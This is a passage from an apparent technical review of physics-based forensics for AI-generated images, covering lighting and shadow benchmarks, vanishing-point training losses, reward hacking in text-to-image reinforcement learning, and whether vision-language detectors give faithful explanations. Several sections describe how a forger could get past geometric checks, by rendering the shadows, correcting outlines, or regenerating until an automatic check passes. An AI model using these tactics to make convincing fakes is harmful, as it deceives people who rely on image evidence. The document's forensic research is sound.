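The way GPT Image 1.5 edits may have added to the gap. Its results resembled the real photographs less in structure than those of any other generator in the main comparison, with an SSIM of 0.697 for turning on and 0.680 for turning off. If it redraws the scene and shifts an edge by two pixels, the ratio image compares a bright pixel with a dark neighbour and registers a false change in light. A viewer would not notice, and a question about the region would not pick it up. But GPT Image 1.5 also had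 the worst turn-on result on the low-frequency error, which ignores strong edges, so shifted edges probably explain only part of its low rank. (Two vision-language models that had to pick the real photograph from a pair did not reproduce the 3DLP ranking either.)

Both benchmarks cover generators that their makers have since replaced or may soon replace. GPT Image 1.5 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI announced a newer version in November 2026 (*Introducing Images 2.6*).

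### What an examiner could use

Good 3DLP results do not imply that fully generated rooms would pass a geometric test. The floor, walls and furniture in a 3DLP image come from a photograph of a real room, so their edges should still share the correct vanishing points unless the generator redraws them badly. The photograph also already contains the shadows from other lights. Adding one lamp to this scene is easier than generating the whole room.

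An edited image will therefore probably pass a vanishing-point test, and the examiner's evidence lies in whatever the edit changed. The shadow test is more promising because the lamp is visible in the picture. Küchler and colleagues did not run it, and their score does not convert to an angle.

An average over the whole image can hide a decisive error. Suppose the shadow of a chair leg is 300 pixels long and 10 wide, and the generator draws its far end 40 pixels from the correct place, making its direction wrong by about 7.6°. Roughly 6,000 of the million or so pixels in a 3DLP image are then wrong. If each is wrong by two units, the SIE rises by only 0.012. An examiner who marks both ends of the shadow to within a pixel could misjudge its direction by about 0.4°, so the error would be easy to measure. In contrast, a wall that is slightly too bright everywhere can raise the SIE considerably,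 even though the examiner could not draw any lines to test it.

The examiner also lacks the real lamp-on photograph that makes 3DLP precise. Without it, nobody can calculate *R*, and a smooth error in brightness could equally come from a lampshade or a slightly glossy wall. The areas with the largest errors are of limited help because they receive little lamp light and their shadows are faint.

Giroux and colleagues built a benchmark that measures lighting in degrees, which allows a more direct comparison with forensic tests. They started with indoor photographs that included a grey ball and were lit by a flash from a known direction. They covered the ball with a flat grey disc, asked 16 generators to draw a matte ball in its place, and estimated the direction of the light from the drawn ball's shading. The median error ranged from 11.4° for FLUX.1 Fill, released in 2024, to 34.8° for Stable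 Diffusion 3.5. FLUX.2 Dev, one of the 3DLP generators, was off by 15.8°. Some of this may be measurement error, which Giroux and colleagues put at no more than 9.35°.

Errors of 11° to 16° are hard to detect with the existing tests. A nearby lamp alone can skew the outline test's result by almost as much, and the shadow test needs dozens of constraints to detect a difference of this size reliably, more than most pictures provide.

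The size of the error depended heavily on the direction of the light. When the light came from the front, the median error was about 11.5°, averaged over all but the three weakest generators. It was 20° to 23° for light from the side and 42° for light from above and behind the ball. The generators tended to draw the ball as if the light came from nearer the camera than it did. A lighting test is therefore more likely to detect an object inserted into a strongly backlit scene than one lit from the front.

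Repeated editing may also help the examiner, because a forger who refines a picture through a long series of requests may add a new lighting error each time. In 50 scenes with two lamps, Küchler and colleagues asked the generators to switch on both lamps, either in one edit or in two. Nano Banana Pro's error was 0.736 with one edit and 1.307 with two, and all the other generators also did worse with two.

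## Whether generators will learn the constraints

The remaining errors could disappear if generators learn the physics as a by-product of training on more photographs, as Farid expected in 2022, or if developers train them on it deliberately. Generators already represent scenes roughly in three dimensions, and deliberate training has reduced their geometric errors but not eliminated them.

### What generators already represent

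*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) tested whether the first version of Stable Diffusion represents depth internally, although it was trained on images without any depth information. The researchers generated several hundred pictures, each in 15 denoising steps, and recorded the numbers inside the network at each step. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the depth at each point as a weighted sum of those numbers. A probe this simple can compute little itself, so a good prediction implies that the network has already computed most of the depth information.

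At the last step, the probe's average error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for a copy of the network with random weights. The error was already 0.53 at step 5, when the picture still looks mostly like noise. In one example, an ordinary depth estimator produced nothing useful from the unfinished picture until step 11.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the generator uses this information. They changed its internal numbers so that a probe would place the main object somewhere else, but kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the finished picture tended to move to the new place. Its median overlap with the intended position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the baseline, where 1 is perfect overlap.

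Other kinds of generator contain similar information. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) added a suitable offset to the internal code of StyleGAN, a GAN, which then produced maps of surface direction, depth, surface colour or shading instead of a picture, without retraining. In *Generative Models*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) recovered the same four maps from GANs, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece. They needed as few as 250 labelled images and increased the number of weights in the models by less than 1%. They kept training light because more of it could have added information about depth instead of revealing what the models already contained. Better versions of Stable Diffusion and better face generators gave more accurate maps, which supports Farid's forecast.

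The most recent evidence comes from Nano Banana Pro, which had the lowest errors in 3DLP. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, 2026) trained it further on data that included a small share of examples whose correct output was a map, such as a picture whose colours stand for distances. All the distance examples came from rendered scenes. On four standard collections of photographs, the tuned model's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth at about 93% of points, compared with 92% for Depth Anything 3, a specialist model. Gabeur and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator had already learned what it needed before the extra training.

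But a generator can represent a scene's depth well and still draw an inconsistent scene. If a generated kitchen has a crooked worktop, the depth map recovered from it will include the crooked worktop. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, which shares an author, Anand Bhattad, with the StyleGAN study, found geometric differences between generated images and photographs. This is compatible with the StyleGAN study's finding.

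The recovered information is also imprecise by forensic standards. On indoor photographs, the tuned Nano Banana Pro's estimates of surface direction had a mean error of 15.5° and a median error of 9.3°, both the lowest among the methods compared. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, tilting a level worktop 3° towards the camera moves its vanishing point about 50 pixels off the horizon. These figures do not predict the size of errors in generated images, because reading a photograph is a different task from drawing a picture. They do show that a model could beat specialist software at reading photographs and still draw pictures with errors that an examiner can measure.

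### Why ordinary training may leave small errors

Most training losses, the scores a model learns to minimise, measure image quality or how well the picture follows the prompt. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints*, argue that generators can therefore neglect perspective, shadows and lighting. These losses do penalise such errors indirectly, because the errors produce wrong pixels, but the penalty is small for errors like the misdirected chair shadow in the 3DLP example.

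The way a generator forms a picture may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues found that changes late in the denoising could no longer move the main object effectively, so the generator settles the layout early. Some of the internal layers they examined divide a 512-pixel image into 32 × 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. The 3° tilt in the earlier vanishing-point example moves the far end of a 236-pixel edge by about 12 pixels, less than one cell. This may explain why a layout can be roughly right but off by a few degrees. However, each cell holds many numbers and could encode finer positions, so the generator may still be able to place the edge correctly.

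After this first stage of training, developers often tune a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring images more likely. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the open generator Janus-Pro with rewards for human preference, the presence of the requested objects and a match with the prompt. With every reward, and with a combination of two, the generator produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged together.

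To find out why the rewards had not prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible flaws. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These flaws are mostly local, and Hong and colleagues did not test vanishing points or shadow directions. Still, a reward that doesn't penalize a warped racket probably won't penalize a worktop whose vanishing point is 50 pixels off.

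In the same study, Hong and colleagues tested a remedy. They used about 200 labelled images to optimise the instructions for a vision-language model that looks for unrealistic flaws. Used as a reward, this model favoured the clean image 80% of the time. When they added it to the human-preference reward, the generator's realism score on one benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A developer whose product competes on looks might not accept that trade-off.

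### Adding vanishing points to the training loss

Upadhyay and colleagues added a perspective term to the training loss. They used about 50,000 photographs of London with known vanishing points to tune a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that takes a depth map as well as a prompt. During training, the model receives a photograph with added noise and estimates the clean picture. The new term compares the estimate with the original photograph to check whether edges pointing to the photograph's vanishing points are in the same places in both.

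For each vanishing point **v**, the program sweeps rays across the picture. Along ray *i*, it adds up

*D*ᵢ = Σ |**d**ᵢ · **G**|

where **G** is the brightness gradient at each pixel, which points across an edge and is larger for a sharper edge, and **d**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the ray. *D*ᵢ is large when a strong edge runs along the ray. The program compares the whole set of *D* values in the estimate with the set in the photograph, averages the difference over the vanishing points, and adds it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.01.

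Fifty people then ranked images by realism. They ranked the tuned model's image above the original model's 69.6% of the time, and above the image from a model tuned on the same photographs without the new loss 67.5% of the time. The second comparison shows that the loss itself helped. But the original model's images also had visibly bent lines and distorted windows, so participants may have been responding to these rather than to the position of a vanishing point.

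*ControlVP*, from the University of Tokyo, tackles small angular errors more directly, by editing existing pictures. The user marks where the vanishing point should be, draws the correct outline of a building and marks the incorrect outline, which takes at least five taps. The program then regenerates only the area between the two outlines.

Its loss also compares edges in an estimated picture with those in the original photograph, but it concentrates on edges that point almost exactly at the vanishing point. Let *M* be the strength of the edge at a pixel and θ the angle between that edge and the direction to the vanishing point. The program calculates

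*S* = Σ *M* · σ(θ₀ − θ)

where θ₀ is a threshold angle and σ is a smooth switch that gives edges within the threshold more weight than those outside it. The loss is the squared difference between *S* in the estimate and *S* in the photograph, averaged over the vanishing points.

The earlier loss multiplies an edge's strength by the cosine of its angular error. At 3° the cosine is 0.999, so the loss can detect a small tilt only because the tilted edge spreads over neighbouring rays. In an otherwise identical version of ControlVP that used the earlier loss, the vanishing point was within 3° of its target in 67.7% of cases, about the same as with no geometric loss (67.8%). With the new loss, the figure was 73.1%.

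The Tokyo researchers tested the complete tool on images from three generators. The table gives the share of vanishing points within 3° of the target.

| Source of images | Before correction | Ordinary inpainting | Depth map and earlier loss | ControlVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.2% | 73.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 70.0% | 69.8% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| PixArt-α | 76.0% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 88.6% |

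These are clear improvements, but the measure is lenient. When the software finds several vanishing points, it counts only the one closest to the target, so an image can score well even if some of its edges point elsewhere. This probably explains why the uncorrected images scored 61% to 76% even though the researchers had chosen them for their errors. The 3° limit is also generous. In the earlier example, where the focal length is 1000 pixels, a 3° error could move the vanishing point from (500, 0) to about (567, 0), so an image could count as accurate here and still fail an examiner's test.

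The tool corrects buildings but not road markings. Someone also has to decide which edges are meant to be parallel, because a single picture isn't enough to tell. That makes correcting thousands of images slow, but a forger preparing one important fake could easily spare the time.

### Learning from rendered scenes

Unlike most photographs, rendered scenes come with labels for their vanishing points, lamps and mirrors, because rendering software needs the position of everything in a scene to draw it. Mirrors are a natural place to start, since Farid had suggested that generators handle mirrors badly because they are rare in the training images.

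*Reflecting Reality* (2024) applies the same hypothesis, using 198,204 rendered images of objects in front of mirrors, compared with 3,049 photographs in an earlier collection of real mirrors. *MirrorVerse* enlarges the rendered collection and trains in three stages, and its model outperforms earlier ones at filling in mirror reflections. This supports the idea that scarce examples were part of the problem. But the paper still describes real-world scenes as a challenge, so a model that has learned to reflect rendered objects will not necessarily reflect a real scene correctly.

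A renderer can also supply the geometry each time someone makes a picture, leaving only the appearance to the generator. Upadhyay and colleagues produced training data this way, using their model to turn depth maps from rendered city and driving scenes into about 155,000 realistic pictures.

A depth map fixes the shapes in a scene but doesn't specify the lighting, so the generator still has to produce the shadows itself. A forger could avoid this by rendering the shadows and reflections too, and using the generator only to make the surfaces look real. The result should pass the geometric tests unless the generator moves something. This takes some skill with 3D software, but it doesn't require generators to learn any physics.

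### Turning a check into a reward

A check can guide training even if nobody can write it as a smooth loss, provided that software can run it on many outputs and rank them. Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, using a rule from two-view geometry. When a camera moves through a static scene, a point in one frame can appear in another frame only on a particular line, called its epipolar line. The distance between that line and the point's position in the second frame therefore measures geometric error.

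They generated three videos from each prompt, ranked them by this error and trained the generator to favour the more consistent ones. Generating the videos took about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time, and the tuning took two days on four cards. The error fell by 31%, from 0.190 to 0.131, and the share of videos that people judged consistent rose from 54% to 72%.

The improvement hardly carried over to a different geometric measure. Kupyn and colleagues also scored the frames with a perspective classifier from Sarkar and colleagues, and the average score rose only from 0.426 to 0.428. They call this measure noisy, and such classifiers may respond to more than geometric errors, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a generator trained on one check improves mainly on that check.

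A generator can also satisfy a check in unwanted ways. A video that repeats one still frame has no geometric error, so Kupyn and colleagues had to reward movement. Even so, the tuned model's videos moved slightly less than before. A more aggressive training method lowered the error to 0.068 but caused strong artifacts. *VideoGPA* (2026) reports that frozen areas and collapsed textures can pass checks on pairs of frames, and instead requires a single three-dimensional scene to explain all the frames. Kupyn and colleagues found that a similar whole-scene score worked about as well as their own.

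Still images could have the same problem. A generator trained to pass the shadow test could improve its score without learning where shadows belong, by drawing fewer shadows or making them soft. An examiner would then have less to measure.

Detection research could also help generators learn the constraints. *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to find flaws in generated images and to repair them, and reports that each task helps the other. Once researchers publish an automatic check, developers can use it to train generators. The manual shadow test is safer for now because someone has to match each shadow to its object, but in a rendered scene the software can supply the matches.

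### Who needs correct geometry

Viewers overlook many errors in perspective and shadows, so ordinary users may never ask developers to fix them. If everyone judged images at a glance, generators could keep making these errors indefinitely.

Video weakens this argument. A slightly misaligned wall may go unnoticed in a still, but in a video it can bend or jump as the camera moves. The people who judged the videos in the study by Kupyn and colleagues saw the difference. The paper lists five later projects, all from 2026, that also train video generators for geometric consistency. Film-makers need this consistency because a room has to keep its shape from one shot to the next.

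Commercial users also want physically consistent images. A furniture company that places a real lamp in a generated room wants its light to fall naturally and the mirror behind it to show the correct side of the lamp. Du and colleagues mention relighting and combining objects from different pictures as uses for the scene information inside generators. The 3DLP results show that some editors already relight a room well.

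Robotics researchers have a different reason to want accurate perspective, since they can train machines on generated scenes. So far the measured benefit is modest. Upadhyay and colleagues tuned a depth estimator on generated driving scenes. Its error on real scenes fell from 5.03 to 4.77 with images from the original generator, and to 4.67 with images from the improved one. The changes to the generator account for only about a quarter of the total gain, and the rest came from the extra images.

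Each of these customers will tolerate some error. A film-maker needs walls that look steady, and a driving model can probably cope with a vanishing point that is 20 pixels off. Commercial demand will make errors smaller, but developers have no obvious reason to continue until the errors are too small for an examiner to measure. Architecture and 3D reconstruction, which ControlVP lists as uses, are stricter and could push developers closer to that point. Developers may also reach it unintentionally, if the easiest way to satisfy film-makers is to build generators around an explicit 3D scene.

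### One violation against many constraints

Defenders of physical checks can argue that the examiner has a lasting advantage, because a forger has to satisfy every constraint in the picture while the examiner needs to find only one violation. Even a generator that satisfies most constraints should therefore violate at least one.

Suppose each check catches 10% of generated images, and the checks are independent. Ten checks then catch 65% and twenty catch 88%. But if the examiner wrongly fails 2% of real photographs on each check, twenty checks will wrongly fail 33% of them. Failing at least one of twenty checks therefore multiplies the odds that an image is generated by only about 2.6, compared with 5 for failing a check that is used alone.

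An examiner can prevent this by requiring a larger violation before an image fails a check. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2% with twenty checks, each check can wrongly fail only about 0.1% of real photographs. Whether the advantage remains depends on how many generated images still fail at that stricter limit. The change hardly matters for a shadow that points 40° the wrong way, but much of the advantage could disappear for errors of two or three degrees.

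The argument also assumes that errors occur independently. That may be roughly true of a generator that draws each shadow separately, but a renderer calculates all the shadows from one lamp. If the lamp is in the right place, twenty shadows are no harder to get right than one. The same would be true of a generator built around an explicit 3D scene. Having many constraints therefore helps an examiner mainly against forgers who correct mistakes one at a time and generators that don't use a single model of the whole scene.

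Many pictures don't contain twenty constraints, and a forger can ask for one with very few, such as a scene with an overcast sky, a plain background and no mirrors. The forger can also generate several versions and keep one that passes. If 90% of a generator's images fail a check, a forger needs ten attempts on average to get one that passes, which may take only minutes if the check is automatic.

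However, the forger isn't completely free to choose the scene. A fake photograph of a politician at an outdoor rally has to show the rally, and if other photographs show bright sun that day, an overcast version will look suspicious. If the picture includes a famous building, anyone can look up the true directions of its edges. The examiner's advantage is therefore greatest for fakes of well-documented public events and smallest for portraits, close-ups and private scenes, where the forger decides almost everything in the picture.

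### Errors left in on purpose

Farid has suggested that developers deliberately leave slight perspective errors in generated images. The errors would serve as a watermark in the geometry of the scene. They should survive a screenshot or heavy compression better than a pattern hidden in the pixels, and an expert could use a ruler to show them to a jury.

Developers would find it difficult to choose the size of the error. A deliberate tilt of 2° would be measurable on a long edge, but uncorrected lens distortion can change an edge's direction by about as much, so a genuine photograph could appear to carry the mark. A larger tilt would reduce this risk but be easier to notice. Developers could instead use a distinctive combination of errors, which would be less likely to arise by accident, but this would work only in pictures with many straight edges.

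Architects, film-makers and robotics researchers would also be paying for a generator with a built-in perspective error. A developer could offer them an unmarked version, but forgers would then try to get it. A conventional watermark needs no parallel lines and doesn't distort the geometry, so it is the better choice for most images. The perspective error would be useful mainly as a backup for images of buildings and interiors, in case the watermark does not survive.

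The deliberate error also requires the developer to cooperate, as a conventional watermark does. A forger who learned of the error could remove it by correcting the outlines with a tool such as ControlVP.

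## Software that looks for physical errors

To run the shadow test without an analyst, software would have to find the shadows in a picture and match them to the objects that cast them before running the linear program by Kee and colleagues. Researchers have mostly avoided these two steps by training networks to classify pictures directly, sometimes adding a physical formula or a written explanation. These networks are fast enough to screen uploads, but they may have learned to separate their training images by something other than physics. The same doubt applies to the geometry classifiers of Sarkar and colleagues.

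### A reflectance formula inside a detector

Kumari, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *Light2Lie*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, built a detector around the way shiny surfaces reflect light. According to Fresnel's law, a surface reflects more of the light that strikes it at a shallow angle, which is why a window seen from the side can look like a mirror. Computer graphics uses a simple approximation:

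*F* = *F₀* + (1 − *F₀*)(1 − cos θ)⁵

Here *F₀* is the share of light the surface reflects when it arrives head-on, and θ is the angle away from head-on. For glass or plastic, *F₀* is about 0.04, so the surface reflects 4% of the light head-on, 7% at 60° and 41% at 80°. For polished silver, *F₀* is roughly 0.96.

Graphics software treats a rough surface as a mass of microscopic mirrors that face slightly different ways. To predict the strength of a highlight, it combines *F* with *D*, which measures how many of these mirrors are tilted the right way to send light to the viewer, and *G*, the share of them that their neighbours don't block:

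*s* = *DFG* / (**n** · **v**)

As before, **n** is the surface normal and **v** points towards the camera.

A renderer is given the shapes, materials and lamps that go into this formula. Light2Lie has only the picture, so it estimates them. It runs the picture through a general image-recognition network and turns the resulting features into a height map, treating busy texture and strong edges as relief. The slopes of this map serve as surface normals, so a flat wall with patterned wallpaper would probably come out bumpy. Light2Lie then constructs a light direction for each point from the normals and an estimate of roughness, without looking for a lamp.

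The estimate of *F₀* is the least physical part. Kumari and colleagues trained a network to output 0.04 for every real image and 0.96 for every generated one, assuming that generated surfaces look smoother and more reflective. The target is therefore 0.04 even for a photograph of a silver teapot, and 0.96 even for a generated picture of a wool jumper. The network predicts whether the image is real, using a scale from optics.

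All else being equal, the formula then gives a generated image a head-on score 24 times as high as a real one. In a test on StyleGAN faces, *s* clustered around 0.3 for generated images and mostly stayed below 0.04 for real ones. The training targets alone could produce this gap, so the gap is not evidence that the generated faces reflect light incorrectly.

On StyleGAN images, *F₀* alone gave 98.07% accuracy, the same as the complete score *s*, which also uses normals, roughness and light directions. Ordinary visual features gave 89.9%, and Kumari and colleagues take the difference as a sign that their system relies on physical characteristics. But *F₀* came from a network trained on the labels "real" and "generated", so the higher accuracy can't establish that.

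The real images also give reason to doubt that the system tests reflectance. They included artworks and anime made by people as well as photographs. Highlights in such works need not obey Fresnel's law, so a reflectance test would have no basis for grouping them with photographs.

Most of the generated images came from older generators, including DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and StyleGAN. When Light2Lie had trained on images from the same source, it caught 92% to 99% of the generated images and correctly cleared 91% to 99% of the real ones. Kumari and colleagues then tested it on images from DreamStudio, a commercial interface to Stable Diffusion, without training it on them:

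| Category | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| Disasters | 67.2% | 42.2% |
| Instagram | 44.9% | 18.6% |
| News | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| Pixiv (anime) | 46.7% | 34.6% |

The balanced accuracy averaged about 60% across the five categories, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model with no special training for the task, averaged 59% on the same images.

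Kumari and colleagues attribute the poor result on news pictures to compression, downsizing and professional processing, which remove the fine surface variation that the method uses. None of these steps would change the direction of a shadow. Light2Lie therefore has the main weakness of a pixel-statistics detector, and is most likely one itself. Its formula comes from physics, but it has probably learned to detect a feature that tends to accompany AI generation, such as unusually smooth texture.

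### Ten violations in rendered rooms

A more direct way to find out whether software recognises physical errors is to change the physics of a scene and leave the rest alone. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, did this with a renderer. They created 500 simple rooms containing balls, boxes and cylinders. For each room they made one correct image and ten faulty ones, 5,500 images in all. The ten faults were:

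- **Shadows:** a shadow in the wrong direction, a missing shadow, a missing dark edge where an object touches the floor, and a shadow that implies a different light from the object's shading.
- **Reflections and highlights:** a missing reflection, a reflection at the wrong angle, a reflection of the wrong object, and a misplaced highlight.
- **Position:** an object that floats, and an object that hides something in front of it.

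Esfahani and colleagues trained three open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 300 of the rooms. Each model had to decide whether an image contained a fault, name it, draw a box around the affected area and explain what was wrong. The score for naming is the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the 11 labels (ten faults and "correct"). A label's F1 combines the share of its images that the model finds with the share of the model's uses of the label that are right. A perfect score is 100.

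The models scored 64.0 (LLaVA), 67.8 (Qwen) and 66.0 (InternVL) on unseen rooms. They flagged more than 99% of the faulty images, but also 14% to 17% of the correct ones. By the earlier reasoning about odds, a warning from LLaVA would multiply the odds of a violation by only about 7, even in these simple rooms.

The researchers then tested LLaVA on two harder sets. One contained new shapes, materials and lighting. The other looked like the training rooms, but the researchers created each kind of violation with a method they had not used in training.

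| Test images | Naming the violation (macro-F1) | Violation or not (macro-F1) | Overlap with the correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rooms | 64.0 | 94.8 | 60.5% |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4 | 86.7 | 50.6% |
| Violations built by a new method | 40.8 | 77.9 | 41.7% |
| Three people, new rooms | 82.0 | 96.0 | 74.0% |

The drop from 64.0 to 40.8 is the most important result. The researchers can make a shadow point in the wrong direction by moving the light in the renderer, or by rendering the shadow separately under another light and pasting it into the correct image. Both methods break the same physical rule, so a model that compared the shadow with the light should recognise both. But pasting can leave a faint edge around the shadow, and removing a shadow can leave a patch that is too smooth. A model that had learned to look for such traces would do well until the traces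 changed.

The new method may also have produced violations that are harder to see. Esfahani and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the size of the affected area and the strength of the change, but the human raters judged only the standard images, so the study did not check this directly. Even so, LLaVA lost twice as many points with the new method as with new shapes, materials and lighting (23.2 compared with 11.6), which is hard to explain if the model had mainly learned physical rules.

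An earlier pilot suggests which errors LLaVA missed. The model correctly named every missing shadow, but only 12% of the shadows in the wrong direction and none of those that conflicted with the object's shading. Esfahani and colleagues had deliberately made the last two categories similar, so some confusion was likely. Still, shadow direction is what the manual test measures.

These results have limited bearing on the best models of 2026. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, the researchers left the visual part of each model unchanged during training, and they report results on the two harder sets only for LLaVA. The training also transferred poorly to real editing errors. LLaVA answered 38.6% of the PICABench questions correctly after training on rendered rooms alone and 49.1% after further training on 20,000 edited images. These are yes-or-no questions, so neither figure is clearly better than guessing.

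### The same model on a lamp and on a face

Küchler and colleagues tested two much stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on lighting in real rooms. Each model saw the real photograph with the lamp switched on next to a generated version, and had to choose the one with more realistic lighting. The table shows how often each model chose the photograph, with the generators listed from most to least accurate in 3DLP. Guessing would give 50%.

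| Generator | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| FLUX.2 Max | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 65.9% | 67.6% |

Gemini was no better at picking out the photograph against GPT Image 1.5, which made the largest errors when turning the lamp on, than against Nano Banana Pro, which made the smallest. If the models had judged the accuracy of the lighting, the photograph should have been easiest to pick out against GPT Image 1.5.

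With FLUX.2 Max, both models preferred the generated picture 72% to 75% of the time, so they must have detected some consistent difference between the pictures and taken it as a sign of realism. Küchler and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can judge whether lighting is broadly plausible but cannot yet make precise physical evaluations.

Some vision–language models now detect AI-generated portraits better than people do. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 66 real faces and 132 versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also mislabelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

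Both studies tested GPT-5.5. It scored 87.1% on the portraits but did no better than chance on Nano Banana Pro's lighting. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different generators and Küchler and colleagues did not test the newer GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. A portrait generated in 2025 can differ from a photograph in skin, hair and overall finish, whereas the two pictures in the 3DLP test show the same room and differ mainly in the light from one lamp. A model can therefore be good at spotting generated faces without being able to check the lighting in a room.

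The one-sentence explanations that came with the models' answers fit this reading. Kim and colleagues sorted 3,738 of them by the cues they mentioned. Excessive smoothness appeared in 49.4%, skin texture in 45.4%, an uncanny or too-perfect look in 45.3%, and lighting and shadows in 43.0%. Only 10.3% mentioned the eyes, where an examiner would look for mismatched highlights.

The models' verdicts were also inconsistent, so an expert witness would have trouble defending the method. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times, changing the four labelled example pictures that each model saw first. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. GPT-5.5 gave a different answer for 9.1% of the portraits when run again with the same prompt.

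### When the stated reason is not the real one

A model that answers "AI-generated" and cites inconsistent shadows may not have based its answer on the shadows. An explanation is called faithful if it gives the real basis for the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, counts reasoning as faithful only if it supports the answer that follows and changing the reasoning can change the output.

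Kim and colleagues found that the cues models cited most often mainly reflected their verdicts. Answers that mentioned excessive smoothness were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on generated portraits, but 77.6 points less often on real photographs. One would expect this if models tend to describe skin as too smooth once they have decided an image is AI-generated, whatever the skin looks like.

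The comparison is partly circular, though, because hardly anyone would call a face too smooth and then judge it real. Looking only at the "AI-generated" answers is more informative. Those that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than the rest, so the cue carried some information, but this doesn't establish that smoothness caused the verdict.

Developers often produce training data in a way that encourages such explanations. For *AIGI-Holmes* (2025), a detector that explains its verdicts, they told a model that an image was AI-generated and asked it for clues, suggesting shadows and vanishing points among others. The prompt in *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) also gave the correct label first, then a checklist that included perspective, lighting and shadows. An annotator given the answer can always write that the shadows look unnatural. A detector trained on such text can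 learn to associate that phrase with generated images without learning to examine shadows.

*ForenX* (2025) reports that machine-written captions did not match human reasoning, and adds notes from people about what made each image look generated. These notes should make the explanations more sensible, but a detector can also learn to repeat sensible explanations without using them to judge the image.

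Training a detector to explain its verdicts may nevertheless improve its accuracy. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) cites a detector called FakeVLM, whose accuracy rose by 2.7 points when its developers trained it to write explanations instead of giving only a verdict. Describing visible faults may help a model learn useful features. Even so, its explanation of a particular verdict can misstate what the verdict was based on.

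One way to test a model's explanation is to edit the evidence it cites and ask again, as *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does for general questions about images. Suppose a model says it rejected a picture because a chair's shadow points towards the lamp. A researcher could correct the shadow and resubmit the picture. If the verdict changes, that is some evidence that the model used the shadow, although the edit may also have disturbed pixel traces. If the verdict stays the same, the shadow was not essential, but the model may have had other good reasons.

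*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test into training. Its detector divides the image into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and scores how strongly each one supports a verdict of "fake". Training rewards the detector for keeping that verdict when only the high-scoring patches remain, and for losing confidence when they are removed. A language model then writes an explanation guided by the scores. The explanations' score on a standard measure of invented artifacts fell from 0.73 to 0.54 (lower is better).

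This is progress, but at a score of 0.54 the explanations still contain a lot of invention. The scores also measure only where the evidence is, not what kind it is. Zhang and colleagues find candidate patches with a pixel-level test, shrinking and re-enlarging the image and measuring how the fine detail changes. If an explanation mentions odd lighting on a cheek, the detector may well have relied on that cheek, but because of its fine texture rather than its lighting.

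### A detector that calls a shadow tool

Separate measuring tools could tie a detector's explanation more closely to its verdict. In *ClueAegis*, Cao, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to choose one of 12 "skills" for each image, such as checking shadows, text or anatomy. For some skills, the model then calls a tool and receives its output as a second picture before giving a verdict. An examiner can inspect that output, an advantage over a detector that offers only text.

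The shadow skill calls an existing network that finds objects and their shadows. The lighting skill calls DeepLSD, which finds straight line segments. The model is then prompted to use these segments to compare the direction and intensity of the light, the highlights and the reflections. Straight segments would be useful for finding vanishing points, but they contain no information about brightness, so DeepLSD can't supply the evidence needed to check lighting.

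ClueAegis correctly classified 99.7% of the images in the shadow part of its benchmark. CNNSpot, the old pixel-statistics detector, reached 93.0% on the same images after training on the same data. A detector can therefore classify most of these images without reasoning about shadows, so ClueAegis's high score does not show that it used shadows. The labels are also uncertain, because another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, selected the skill that exposed each generated image. An image may be in the shadow group only because Qwen3-VL gave shadows as its reason.

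Cao and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributes, and found that the skills helped a trained model more than an untrained one. The untrained model averaged 57.8% over three benchmarks, and adding the skills raised this only to 60.0%. Training alone raised the average to 89.8%, and training with the skills raised it to 96.4%.

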